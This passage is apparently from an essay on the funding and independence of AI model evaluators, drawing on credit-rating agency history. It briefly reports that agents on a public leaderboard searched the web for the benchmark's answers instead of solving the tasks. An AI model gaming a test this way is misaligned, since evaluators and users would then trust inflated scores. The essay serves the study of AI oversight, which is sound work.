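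A levy works like a pooled fund that nobody can leave, provided that a law makes it compulsory. Take a vendor with $10 billion in annual revenue and a levy of 0.1 percent:

$10,000,000,000 × 0.001 = $10,000,000 a year.

If each tester costs $400,000 a year, including computing and office space, the money pays for 25 people. Brundage and colleagues put METR at between 21 and 50 staff, so this one vendor could support an organisation of roughly that size with 0.1 percent of its revenue. Five vendors like it would raise $50 million. Because these sums are small, control of the money is a stronger objection than cost. If an industry body spends it, the largest vendors may fund tests on which large vendors do well, and a newcomer would be paying for a ranking designed by its competitors. An independent administrator would help, but everyone paid from the fund would still have a mild interest in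 the industry's growth, since each extra billion dollars of revenue would add a million to the fund.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a central body that would accredit and fund evaluators. This would stop vendors from choosing their own scorers. But an evaluator that fell out with the clearinghouse could lose both its accreditation and its income at once, so it would matter a great deal who appointed the clearinghouse's leaders.

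Insurers have the most natural interest in accurate scores. If a scorer puts the yearly chance of a $100 million claim at 1 percent when it is really 2 percent, the insurer undercharges by about $1 million a year. Brundage and colleagues think insurers and regulators deserve particular attention as payers for this kind of reason. But an insurer has little reason to pay for evidence about damage beyond its policy limit. With cover capped at $100 million, an accident that does $10 billion of damage costs the insurer no more than one that does $100 million. Insurers can also decline to cover AI at all, and some have asked regulators for permission to exclude it. Koivula and Tlaie add that the risks from general-purpose AI, unlike car accidents, could strike everywhere at once, and that insurance will do little without liability laws that make developers pay for harm.

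A regulator can pay private scorers out of fees or taxes and assign them to vendors, so a vendor has no contract to withhold. Its lobbyists can still press the legislature to cut the regulator's budget, but a budget cut is slower and more public than a vendor's decision not to renew a contract.

Buyers would be a good source of funding if they could organise. Suppose a test of medical AI costs $1 million and is worth $50,000 to each of 100 hospitals. The test would be worth $5 million to them together, but no single hospital would pay for it, and if one did, the others could read the results for free. An association could collect $10,000 from each hospital, or the scorer could sell the results only to subscribers, which would keep them from the public. Buyers aren't perfectly neutral either. A hospital that has already installed a model, and may have to defend that choice in court, would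 probably welcome a good score for it.

Brundage and colleagues recommend none of these. They want research on payment models first, because there is little evidence on whether the alternatives work, though a field experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat did test a change of payer directly. They seem right to be cautious about choosing a single model, but their caution is less convincing as a reason to wait, since labs and evaluators are already signing contracts under the arrangement the paper considers risky.

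### Free access as a payment

METR's founder listed free access to models among the organisation's conflicting incentives. If METR would otherwise spend $1 million a year on tokens, a vendor that supplies them for free can impose that cost by withdrawing access. Access to unreleased models is worth more, because METR could not buy it. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) concludes that the company controls the terms whether it pays for an evaluation or merely agrees to one.

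Although no vendor had paid METR anything, its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is unusually frank about the influence of AI companies. METR explains that its work relies on good relations with them, and that this affected both the design of the exercise and smaller decisions. For instance, it had "a relatively high bar" for which redactions it would fight, and in some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main assessment. An editor with no ties to the companies might well have cut the same claims, so readers could not detect a slight bias in these borderline decisions.

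Refusing vendor money doesn't prove that a scorer is independent, because it may still rely on vendors for access. But losing access does less damage than losing fees. METR can't pay salaries with tokens, so if a lab cut it off, its staff would still have jobs and could still test publicly available models. A scorer that needs a lab's fees to make payroll might have to close. Refusing payment removes this financial pressure, but somebody has to guarantee access to remove the rest. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), which examines joint testing by governments, recommends written access terms that last for several years, with computing power that goes directly to each participant.

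### Shares and job offers

The people best able to test AI models often come from the companies that build them. Many were paid partly in shares, and Koivula and Tlaie point out that such shares usually can't be sold for some time. An evaluator with $2 million in a lab's shares loses $20,000 if a critical report lowers their value by 1 percent, no matter who funds the evaluator's employer. Apollo Research doesn't let staff work on evaluations of companies in which they have a financial interest. Transluce does the same when the interest is significant, and counts the holdings of spouses and dependants.

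Hopes of a future job are harder to police than shareholdings. Labs pay far more than nonprofits can, and METR's founder has described competing with them for the same researchers. A tester who hopes to work at a lab has a reason to be agreeable that won't show up in financial records. Bak-Coleman reports, citing METR's own disclosures, that one evaluator on METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job. METR could still correctly answer "No" to the AEF-1 question on simultaneous employment, because that question covers only jobs held at the time. Bak-Coleman also names a METR researcher who had recently left OpenAI and worked on the report that assessed it, though the report's checklist didn't mention the past job.

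The waiting periods that Brundage and colleagues favour would deal with both cases. But the field has only a few hundred specialists, and keeping former lab staff away from their old employer's models for several years would exclude some of the people who understand those models best. Disclosure is much less restrictive. The journal *PNAS* asks authors to declare competing interests from the previous 48 months. AEF-1 could include a similar question, and another about pending job offers, without excluding anyone.

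## The case for public testing bodies and openly published tests

Disclosure rules let users see why they might distrust a private scorer, but users still have to rely on one. Some people would rather treat scoring as a public good, as most countries treat weather observation. Private scorers will tend to do too little scoring because users can read published scores for free.

In one version of this view, the government tests AI models itself or requires vendors to have them tested. In the other, researchers publish their questions, code and results so that anyone can repeat the work instead of trusting the scorer. The two can overlap, as when the UK's AI Security Institute gives away many of its testing tools, including a widely used one called Inspect.

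### The British and American institutes

The AI Security Institute is a research organisation inside the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its job is to test leading models before and after release, advise officials on what it finds, and pay for outside research on making AI safer. It reports funding of £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff, and priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing.

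Its American counterpart, CAISI, has a similar job and much less money. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency, and it also tests foreign models. Congress gave NIST $1.85 billion in the last budget and set aside $10 million of that for CAISI, according to a letter from House members, *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026). That is about half of one percent. A government loan adds roughly $5 million a year. At $400,000 per tester, the total would pay for 37 people. The British institute has almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff, according to *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article in the AI news outlet Transformer.

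Neither institute can force a vendor to hand over a model or delay a launch. Taxpayers pay their staff, but testing is voluntary, so they depend on vendors for access much as METR does. The British institute seems to have achieved more under this arrangement. Transformer notes that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable, their leading models of mid-2026, list several weaknesses found by the British institute and none found by CAISI. However, vendors decide what goes into these documents, and CAISI may have reported problems privately.

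### Europe's rule on outside evaluators

The European Union has gone further than either country by making outside evaluation part of how vendors comply with a law. Its AI Act requires the makers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm. Vendors may sign the Code of Practice, which sets out one accepted way to do this, or show in another way that they comply.

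A vendor that signs the Code must have qualified, independent external evaluators test its model, in addition to its own tests. Under Appendix 3, the vendor can skip the external test only if the model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with one that has already been through the process, or if the vendor searched early for qualified evaluators and couldn't appoint any. The Code's example of such a search is a public call open for 20 business days.

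The exception for similar models is sensible for small updates, although the vendor is the first to judge whether the models are similar. The exception for a failed search is more worrying because the field has only a few hundred specialists, and a vendor that offers poor access or an impossible deadline could truthfully report that nobody suitable applied.

The Code also covers models already on the market. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), vendors must give enough independent evaluators free access to their most advanced versions, including versions with minimal safety restrictions, again except where a similarly safe model is available. Vendors must publish how they choose evaluators, and they may not retaliate against anyone who tests and publishes in good faith. From 2 August 2026, the European Commission can demand information and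 access to models and can order recalls, powers that the British and American institutes lack.

### The American voluntary framework

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on frontier AI. It told national security agencies to build a classified benchmark of models' hacking ability, as Reddy explains in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*. The agencies were also told to design a voluntary review framework, under which developers would give the government access to unreleased models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare reported that an earlier draft had allowed 90 days, and that the order gave the review to the security establishment instead of the civilian office that had been doing the testing. The order also disclaimed any power to create a mandatory licence.

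Ten days later the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which forced the company to withdraw them from the public until 1 July. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these events made the framework voluntary in name only, because every developer had seen what happened to Anthropic. A White House official denied that the government approves releases, according to CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026).

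The Center, a progressive think tank critical of the administration, concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Outsiders can't tell, because the government published no threshold that the models had crossed. CAISI appears to have tested the withdrawn model a few days earlier, but Transformer found little sign that the test results affected the decision. So the United States had a competent tester and a way to stop a release, but hardly connected the two.

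The government reportedly finished the framework in early August and kept it secret. Conner (2026), who also wrote the Center's piece, asks in the Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covers, who may read it and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, the British institute could lose early access to American models, which would make the institute much less useful.

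### Outside evaluators in Congress and the states

The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require a developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it had followed its own safety framework. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill in July 2026, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as pending in committee.

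The largest developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, would also have to retain an independent verification organisation, licensed by the Commerce Department, to judge whether their safeguards were good enough. The verifier would report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months, so the developer could not soften a report before officials saw it.

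Anthropic has circulated a rival draft bill, which Politico published in October. Hashim (2026) found in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that it too requires outside evaluation but lets evaluators certify themselves. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and vendors could pay them as long as payment did not depend on the result, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

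| Rule | Who approves the evaluator | What the evaluator judges | Who pays | Government's main power |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Illinois law, audits from 2028 | Nobody in advance; the vendor picks | Whether the vendor complied with the law and its own framework | The vendor, whatever the result | Fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| FRONTIER Act, annual audit | Nobody in advance; the vendor picks | Whether the vendor followed its own framework | The vendor, whatever the result | Fines of up to $1 million per violation per day |
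| FRONTIER Act, verification | The Commerce Department, by licence | Whether the safeguards are adequate | The vendor retains the verifier; the department sets conflict rules | Revoking licences, ordering extra assessments, suspending models |
| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators certify themselves | The vendor's models and practices | The vendor may pay, whatever the result | Asking a court to block a model |

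Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI predicted that auditors under Anthropic's draft would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". That seems right, since the draft would prevent the Commerce Department from ever setting standards for auditors. However, Hashim credits the draft with better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security and on models that escape containment. After the criticism, Anthropic promised to revise its wording on overriding state laws.

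The FRONTIER Act deals better with lenient verifiers. A verifier loses its licence if a model it approved turns out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. Verifiers would therefore have good reason to put their doubts in writing. The Commerce Department could also order a further assessment to reproduce a finding. It could probably use another licensed verifier for this, so the government would need less testing expertise of its own.

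Two parts of the bill weaken this discipline. Verifiers would be immune from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models they had assessed, except where wilful misconduct led to death or serious injury. Perhaps no firm would take the work without this immunity, but it would leave the possible loss of a licence as the main deterrent. The standard is also very loose. Safeguards are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and two honest verifiers could disagree about that by a factor of a hundred. Policy Gradients, a newsletter that supports the bill, predicts that each verifier will build up a track record, but this would happen slowly if the record depends on catastrophes, which are rare.

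Illinois is the only state that requires outside audits of frontier AI developers. The requirement applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, begins on 1 January 2028 and has no equivalent in California or New York, according to Latham & Watkins' briefing *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. New York's legislature had passed a similar requirement, but it was removed during negotiations heavily influenced by industry, according to NYU Stern's *Show Your Work* (2026). Virginia has ordered a study of independent verification. New York City has required independent bias audits of automated hiring tools since 2023, so DLA Piper's (2026) description of the Illinois act as the only American AI law with a third-party audit requirement is too broad if it includes cities.

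An Illinois auditor will check whether a company follows its own safety framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass by following it. Even this modest requirement may not last until the first audit. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office lists the Illinois law among the targets of the FRONTIER Act's ban on new state obligations.

### An auditor of auditors

A licensed evaluator can still do a bad job on a particular model, so one proposal is to copy the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the firms that audit American listed companies. Congress created it in 2002, after Enron's collapse, to replace a system in which accounting firms largely reviewed one another.

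The PCAOB oversees the firms that audit listed companies. It registers the firms, writes standards for them, and sends inspectors to read the files behind a selection of their audits. It inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and smaller ones at least every three years, and it can fine a firm or bar it from the work. Listed companies pay most of the cost through a compulsory fee that rises with their market value. They still choose and pay their own auditors, so the conflict of interest remains, but inspectors with no stake in the contract check the work.

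An AI version would register evaluators and inspect the files on some of their evaluations. Inspectors could read the logs, repeat some of the tests, and compare the declared conflicts of interest with employment records. This would be better at catching evaluators that inflate scores habitually than those that do so occasionally. Suppose an inspector has an even chance of noticing an inflated evaluation when reading its file. In an inspection of four files, an evaluator that inflated every score would escape detection only one time in sixteen, while one that inflated one score in twenty would probably escape.

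The PCAOB's record is mixed. In its 2023 inspections, 46 percent of the audits it reviewed had at least one deficiency serious enough that the auditor lacked sufficient evidence for its opinion. Inspectors deliberately pick riskier audits, so the average audit is probably better, but two decades of inspection had clearly not made all auditors careful. The inspectors were also corruptible. Between 2015 and 2017, staff at the accounting firm KPMG obtained confidential lists of the audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect, with help from former PCAOB employees. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. An AI inspectorate would have to keep its inspection plans secret too, in a much smaller field where people often change employers.

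Such a body would also have fewer agreed standards to inspect against. Accountants had decades of them before the PCAOB arrived, while AI evaluators are still working out how to get a model to show its full ability. An international network of government testing bodies has ten members, including Britain, the United States and the European Union. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the network's first guidance for third-party evaluators, which covers choosing benchmarks, keeping results comparable and recording runs. An inspector could reasonably check whether an evaluator kept proper logs, but it would be much harder to judge whether the evaluator tested for the right dangers, and writing detailed rules on this now might lock in poor methods. Fathom praises the FRONTIER Act for avoiding this by leaving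 the methods to competing verifiers.

### Politics, foreign models and secrecy

Opponents of government testing can point to CAISI's treatment in 2026, which would have left a private scorer with very little credibility. In April the White House removed CAISI's new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days, a decision Transformer attributes partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. In May the Commerce Department took down a web page about CAISI's testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft, and in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments.

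Officials could also pressure vendors. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that if the government can block a lab's revenue, it can extract concessions from the lab, including over what a model may say.

Supporters reply that a law can protect a testing body. The AI Security and Innovation Act, a separate bill in the House, would write CAISI's duties into statute and raise its funding to $20 million. This would make the office harder to abolish, but officials could still ignore it. A duty to publish results by a fixed date would probably do more, because a minister who wanted to suppress a finding would have to break the law. Courts could also help if they could see the evidence. Anthropic's draft gives courts a large role by having them decide every question without deference to the department, which protects vendors from a vindictive government but also slows down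 well-founded orders.

Government testers may also favour their own country's products. In September 2025 CAISI, which is part of the US Commerce Department, published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and found that they trailed American models in ability and security. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, celebrated the report as proof that American AI dominates. CAISI also measured how often the models repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives, which is a fair thing to test, but it did not run a matching test for American official narratives. The security findings may be entirely correct, but a reader in Brazil or India has to separate them from the Commerce Department's stake in trade competition with China.

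Testing by several governments would help, since their interests differ. The international network can compare methods, though China isn't a member. Publishing the tests would probably help more. DeepSeek releases its model weights, the files needed to run a model, so a sceptic can repeat any CAISI test whose questions and settings are public.

Governments have good reason to withhold some material, because a test of whether a model can help build a biological weapon may contain some of the knowledge it is meant to keep from spreading. Canada's institute, in an article summarised by the British institute, argues for as much transparency as possible with "selective disclosure", which means explaining a test's purpose and method while withholding the dangerous material. The American framework fails even this standard, because the government hasn't published the rules for deciding which models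 it covers.

Slow hiring is a weaker objection than it used to be. Britain set up its institute to run like a startup and attracted senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, although governments pay less than AI labs and take longer to recruit. CAISI's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, once led OpenAI's work on aligning models with human intentions. Money looks like the tighter limit in Washington, where White House science director Michael Kratsios told Congress that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026). People recruited from the labs may still own shares in them or hope to work there again, and a public salary doesn't remove those conflicts of interest.

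### Tests that anyone can repeat

Open tests address many of these worries, because a user who can repeat the test doesn't need to know whether the scorer was honest. Stanford University's HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), released in 2022, is an early example. Before HELM, researchers and vendors had tested the average model on only 17.9 percent of the tasks that HELM treats as central, so buyers often had no common test for comparing two models. The Stanford team ran 30 models under the same conditions and raised that figure to 96 percent. It measured accuracy, fairness, efficiency and four other qualities, and published its code, its prompts and the models' answers.

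Princeton University's Holistic Agent Leaderboard, or HAL, does something similar for AI agents, which take many steps and use tools such as a web browser. In a 2025 paper, the Princeton team reported 21,730 runs across nine models and nine benchmarks for about $40,000, or $1.84 a run. The team also shared the full logs, which were more informative than the scores alone because they showed that some agents had searched the web for the benchmark itself instead of solving the problem.

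With logs like these, an outsider can check the marking without paying to run the model again. Suppose a scorer has wrongly passed 5 percent of the answers. If the outsider picks 60 answers at random, the chance of finding at least one bad mark is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95 percent. The hopeful marker who passed four extra borderline answers out of 200 is harder to catch, because only 2 percent of the marks are affected and the outsider might agree with those four passes.

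Rerunning the model checks more, but the score won't match exactly because a model's answers can vary between runs. For example, if a model always gets 300 of 500 questions right, always gets 100 wrong, and has an even chance on each of the other 100, its average score is 70 percent. The number of uncertain questions it gets right has a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 5, or 1 percentage point of the total score. Two honestly conducted runs will therefore typically differ by a point or two. A rerun score of 68 percent would be no reason to accuse anyone, but 62 percent would need an explanation.

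Test results sometimes differ because the model has changed. Most leading vendors keep their weights private and can alter or retire the system behind a product name, so an outsider may not be able to repeat an earlier test. Models with public weights don't have this problem, because anyone can keep a copy.

A successful rerun confirms only that a model gets roughly the reported score on a particular set of questions. It doesn't show whether the questions matter to a hospital, or how many unreleased versions the vendor tried before choosing this one. It also can't replace an audit of the company's own practices. An auditor still needs the access that the FRONTIER Act would provide, and everyone else has to trust the auditor's account.

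Vendors can read published tests too. They can tune a model to the questions, or the questions can end up in its training data by accident, and every rerun will then reproduce the inflated score. HAL encrypts its logs and publishes a tool for decrypting them, so that web scrapers don't collect the answers by accident, but this doesn't stop a vendor from looking at them deliberately. A scorer can use held-out tests instead, but then users have to trust the scorer again. It could reduce this problem by publishing each set of questions after retiring it, so that outsiders could check past scores while the current test stayed private.

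## Does the payer change the score? Credit ratings

Rerunning an AI test can show that a score is false, but not what the scorer would have reported if someone else had paid. Credit ratings offer some evidence on this because the large American agencies sold their ratings to investors for decades, then began charging the companies whose bonds they rated. If the payer matters, ratings should have changed after the switch.

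### Why the agencies changed customers

John Moody published his first ratings of railroad bonds in 1909 and sold them to investors in a book. His competitors also sold their ratings to investors. Moody's began charging issuers in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same for corporate bonds in 1974.

White (2010) argues in *Markets* that regulators made three agencies, Moody's, S&P and Fitch, central to the American bond market by requiring financial institutions to use the agencies' judgements. From the 1930s, for example, regulators barred banks from buying bonds rated below investment grade, the upper part of the rating scale. A bond without a good rating had fewer possible buyers, so its issuer had a reason to pay for one.

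Nobody has settled why the switch came when it did. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, quote White's earlier remark that it coincided with the spread of cheap photocopying. One subscriber could copy the ratings for ten people who had paid nothing, and public AI scores lack paying readers because of the same problem. Another common explanation, compatible with the first, is that the Penn Central railroad's bankruptcy in 1970 frightened investors and made issuers more eager to reassure them.

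Charging issuers was lucrative. In 2008 S&P charged most corporate issuers up to 4.25 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) of the amount borrowed, with a minimum fee of $67,500, so rating a $500 million bond could cost as much as $212,500. The old model of charging investors survived only among smaller agencies. White told the Senate after the financial crisis that three of the smaller officially recognised agencies still used it.

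### S&P before and after 1974

For about four years, until July 1974, Moody's charged bond issuers for ratings while S&P charged investors. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While S&P charged investors, its ratings were lower than Moody's. After it began charging issuers, its ratings rose until they no longer differed from Moody's. A stronger economy can't easily explain this, because it should have raised both agencies' ratings and left the gap between them unchanged.

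Jiang and colleagues, summarizing their paper, put the average rise at about 20 percent of a rating category, which is equivalent to S&P moving one bond in five up by a full category. The better rating cut the interest rate by roughly 10 basis points, which saved the average issuer $51,000 a year in 1974. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds that were likely to bring in higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better grade, as one would expect if money influenced the ratings.

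But a higher rating isn't necessarily less accurate. A company that pays for a rating has a contract with the agency and may share information that it wouldn't make public. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) examined the same switch and found that issuer-paid ratings became more accurate and more timely predictors of default, compared with investor-paid ones. Where the issuer-paid agency was more optimistic, the company also tended to earn higher profits later.

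Both studies could be right. S&P may have learned good news about some companies and been generous to others. Either explanation is consistent with the larger rise for weaker borrowers, since weak companies have the most to gain from leniency and perhaps also the most to explain in private. The link with fees is harder to explain by better information, although large borrowers pay more and may also disclose more. The change of payer seems to have raised ratings modestly, and some of that increase was probably deserved. An AI vendor that pays for an assessment may likewise share records that an uninvited tester would not see.

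### A third agency competes for issuers

Fitch was a minor agency until it grew through mergers and acquisitions in the late 1990s and 2000. In the median industry, it issued fewer than one in ten corporate bond ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007. All three agencies charged issuers throughout, so Fitch's growth tests what happens when vendor-paid scorers have to compete harder for vendors.

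Fitch grew faster in some industries than in others, which let Becker and Milbourn test how ratings from S&P and Moody's changed as Fitch's share of ratings rose. They calculated that share for each industry and year from 1995 to 2006, using about 1.1 million bond ratings. Their main test of company ratings covered 19,630 observations. When Fitch's share was one standard deviation (about 14 percentage points) higher, the average company rating was 0.19 steps higher, equivalent to moving about one company in five up a step, for instance from A− to A.

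The ratings also became less informative. They explained less of the difference in bond yields and were worse at separating safe companies from risky ones. In one version of the test, when Fitch's share was low, companies rated below investment grade were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as investment-grade companies, but only 2.2 times as likely when its share was high.

Becker and Milbourn think reputation is the most likely explanation. In the earlier reputation formula, a new competitor lowers π, so the agency has less to lose by pleasing today's customer.

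The evidence is weaker than an experiment would provide, because Fitch did not choose its industries at random. It might have done well wherever companies were hard to rate. Becker and Milbourn checked this by using company accounts to predict defaults, and the predictions were no worse in the industries where Fitch was strong. They also found no sign that Fitch grew faster in booming industries. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. When they compared each company only with itself over time, the estimate fell to about one company in nine and was only weakly significant. For individual bonds, it was about one in seventeen.

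Competition doesn't always make scorers lenient. Becker and Milbourn cite research finding that more competition made stock analysts better. The big investors who use those analysts' advice also pay for it, indirectly, and the analysts make short-term predictions that can soon be checked. Neither is true of a company that sells ten-year bond ratings to borrowers. The licensing schemes in which private AI verifiers would compete for vendors' business look more like bond ratings than stock analysis, at least for rare dangers.

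### Bundled debt

The ratings that failed worst in 2007 and 2008 were on collateralised debt obligations, or CDOs. A CDO is a fund that buys many loans or bonds and pays for them by selling its own debt in layers, called tranches. The lowest tranche takes the first losses, so the top one loses money only when losses are large. Tranches with the best rating, AAA, paid the lowest interest, so the bank arranging a CDO wanted as much of it as possible to be rated AAA.

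The safety of a top tranche depends heavily on whether the loans default together. Take two loans, each with a 10 percent chance of default, and a tranche that loses money only if both default. If the defaults are independent, the chance of a loss is 1 percent. If both borrowers depend on the same housing market and always default together, the chance is 10 percent. The agencies' computer models for this calculation needed an assumption about how closely the defaults were linked.

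Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, compared one top agency's ratings of 916 CDOs with the output of the agency's own model. According to a 2009 draft, the CDOs dated from 1997 to 2007, and the AAA portion was on average 12.1 percentage points larger than the model allowed. Griffin and Tang found that 84 percent of the departures from the model were upward. For the fifth of CDOs that fared worst, the model would have allowed 42.6 percent of the money to be rated AAA, and the agency added 26.8 percentage points. It added almost nothing for the fifth that fared best.

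An analyst may override a model because it missed something, in which case the overrides should have made the ratings better. Griffin and Tang found that innocent reasons, such as experienced managers or insurance against losses, didn't explain the pattern. CDOs with larger upward adjustments were also downgraded more severely later. The agency was also lenient in applying its published standards for default risk. Only 1.4 percent of the AAA tranches issued before April 2007 met the AAA standard, and most of the rest met only the standard for AA, the next grade down. Griffin and Tang estimate in their draft that those tranches would have averaged BBB, near the bottom of investment grade, if the agency had followed both its model and its standard. The difference was worth about $86 billion across the sample.

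Griffin and Tang (2011), in *Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?*, give more direct evidence about motive by comparing two departments of the same agency. One rated CDOs, while the other monitored them afterwards and had different financial incentives. The rating department used more favourable assumptions, and CDOs were more likely to be downgraded later when those assumptions were especially favourable. Because both departments belonged to the same agency, a general lack of skill there does not explain the difference well.

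Still, part of the disaster was probably honest error. The data that most modellers used included no nationwide fall in house prices, and a model that assumed defaults were only loosely linked would have been too generous even if analysts had not inflated the ratings. Some mistakes were more basic. The 2009 draft notes that the *Financial Times* had found a coding error in Moody's model for a related product, and that S&P had admitted to limited errors affecting five deals. The draft also concedes that direct evidence of misconduct consisted of little more than a few embarrassing emails, out of more than two million that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had examined.

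Bad models can explain why ratings were too high from the start, but not why an agency went above its own model five times out of six, with the largest increases where the model was least favourable. It is much harder to say how much of the damage came from the models and how much from these adjustments. *Credit Rating Agencies In the Crosshairs* (Mayer, 2010) reports that investors held almost 10,000 S&P-rated CDOs at the start of 2008, and that almost half were soon downgraded. Every large agency charged issuers, so there is no comparable set of investor-paid CDO ratings to show how many would have failed anyway.

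### How honest ratings become inflated

Issuers can also get inflated ratings from honest agencies through score shopping, which means asking several agencies for a rating and publishing only the best one.

Suppose three agencies rate the same bond. Each is right on average, but makes an independent error that follows the normal distribution, or bell curve, with standard deviation σ. The average gap between two of these errors, ignoring which is larger, is 2σ/√π, or about 1.13σ. For any three numbers, the distance from the lowest to the highest is half the sum of the three gaps between pairs, so here it averages 3σ/√π, or 1.69σ. Since errors in either direction are equally likely, the highest rating is on average half of that distance above the truth:

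expected inflation = 3σ/(2√π) ≈ 0.85σ.

If a typical error is one step on the rating scale, the published rating will be almost a full step too high on average, even though no agency has deliberately inflated its rating. With two agencies, it will be 0.56 of a step too high. Investors could correct for this if they knew how many agencies the issuer had approached, but the issuer has no reason to tell them. The same arithmetic applies when an AI vendor privately tests several versions of a model and publishes the best score.

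This helps explain why inflation became severe only in the 2000s, although issuers had been paying for ratings since the early 1970s. Skreta and Veldkamp (2009) suggested that it was triggered by products becoming more complex. Agencies mostly agree about a simple bond. If σ is a tenth of a step, approaching three agencies gains the issuer less than a tenth of a step, which probably isn't worth the trouble. For a complicated CDO, σ might be a step and a half, and approaching three agencies then gains nearly 1.3 steps. So the temptation to shop for ratings can stay weak for decades and then grow when products become harder to judge, even though the agencies are as honest as before.

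The figure of 0.85 assumes independent errors, but agencies that use similar methods and data make similar mistakes. If the correlation between their errors is ρ, the inflation shrinks to 0.85σ√(1−ρ), so a correlation of 0.75 halves the inflation. The drawback is that agencies that share their mistakes can all be wrong about the same bond.

Ratings shopping works only if the issuer can suppress ratings it dislikes. Issuers of ordinary American corporate bonds generally can't, because Moody's and S&P rate essentially all of these bonds whether or not the issuer pays. Becker and Milbourn therefore argue that shopping doesn't explain their results. But an agency couldn't rate a CDO without private information from the arranger. If the agency was too strict, the arranger could pay a small fee to break the contract and try another agency. Arrangers also had free copies of the agencies' rating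 software, so they often knew the likely rating before they asked for one.

Even so, shopping among honest agencies doesn't fully explain what went wrong with CDOs. In *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, Griffin, Nickerson and Tang found that tranches rated AAA by both Moody's and S&P did worse than tranches with only one AAA rating. If shopping were the whole explanation, the tranches with two should have been safer, because two independent agencies had approved them. The paper tests shopping against another explanation, catering, in which an agency relaxes its rating to match a more lenient competitor and keep the deal. Catering makes a second opinion much less useful, since the second agency is partly responding to the first.

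### Do agencies paid by investors do better?

Egan-Jones, a small American agency, charged investors for its corporate ratings. In *Can investor-paid credit rating agencies improve the information quality*, Xia (2014) compared S&P's ratings of each company before and after Egan-Jones began to cover it, and found that they became more responsive to changes in credit risk. According to the CFA Institute's 2014 digest of the paper, published under the same title, the market also reacted more strongly when S&P changed a rating.

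The established agencies' ratings got worse when Fitch arrived to compete for fees from the same issuers, but S&P's ratings got better when Egan-Jones arrived, selling its ratings to investors. A plausible reason is that investors with an Egan-Jones rating could more easily notice when S&P was slow or lenient. However, Egan-Jones chose which companies to cover, and it may have chosen ones that were attracting more attention from everyone, including S&P.

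A direct comparison gives less support to investor-paid ratings. Qin and Zhou (2025), in *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?*, compared the corporate ratings of three issuer-paid agencies with those of Egan-Jones and found that neither payment model was consistently stricter or more accurate. S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was more lenient and no more accurate. If Xia is right, this comparison understates what Egan-Jones contributes, because S&P might have been less accurate without it. Still, a user can't pick the better rating just by looking at who paid for it.

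Investors have a stake in the ratings they pay for. Those who own a bond want its rating to stay high, while those who have bet against it want the rating to fall. In January 2013 the SEC sanctioned Egan-Jones for false statements in its application for official recognition. The CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) recounts that Egan-Jones had said it did not know whether its subscribers held long or short positions, meaning bets for or against particular securities. Its staff did know some subscribers' positions, and on at least three occasions such information reached Sean Egan, its founder and main analyst.

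The blog post, by three accounting and finance professors, also describes an experiment in which graduate business students acted as rating analysts. The students received the output of a rating model and learned whether an important client had bet for or against the company. They rated the company higher when the client had bet on it and lower when the client had bet against it. The bias was smaller when the company's other investors were sophisticated enough to notice. Professional analysts might be more or less biased than the students, who favored the client's position even though they had no real client to lose.

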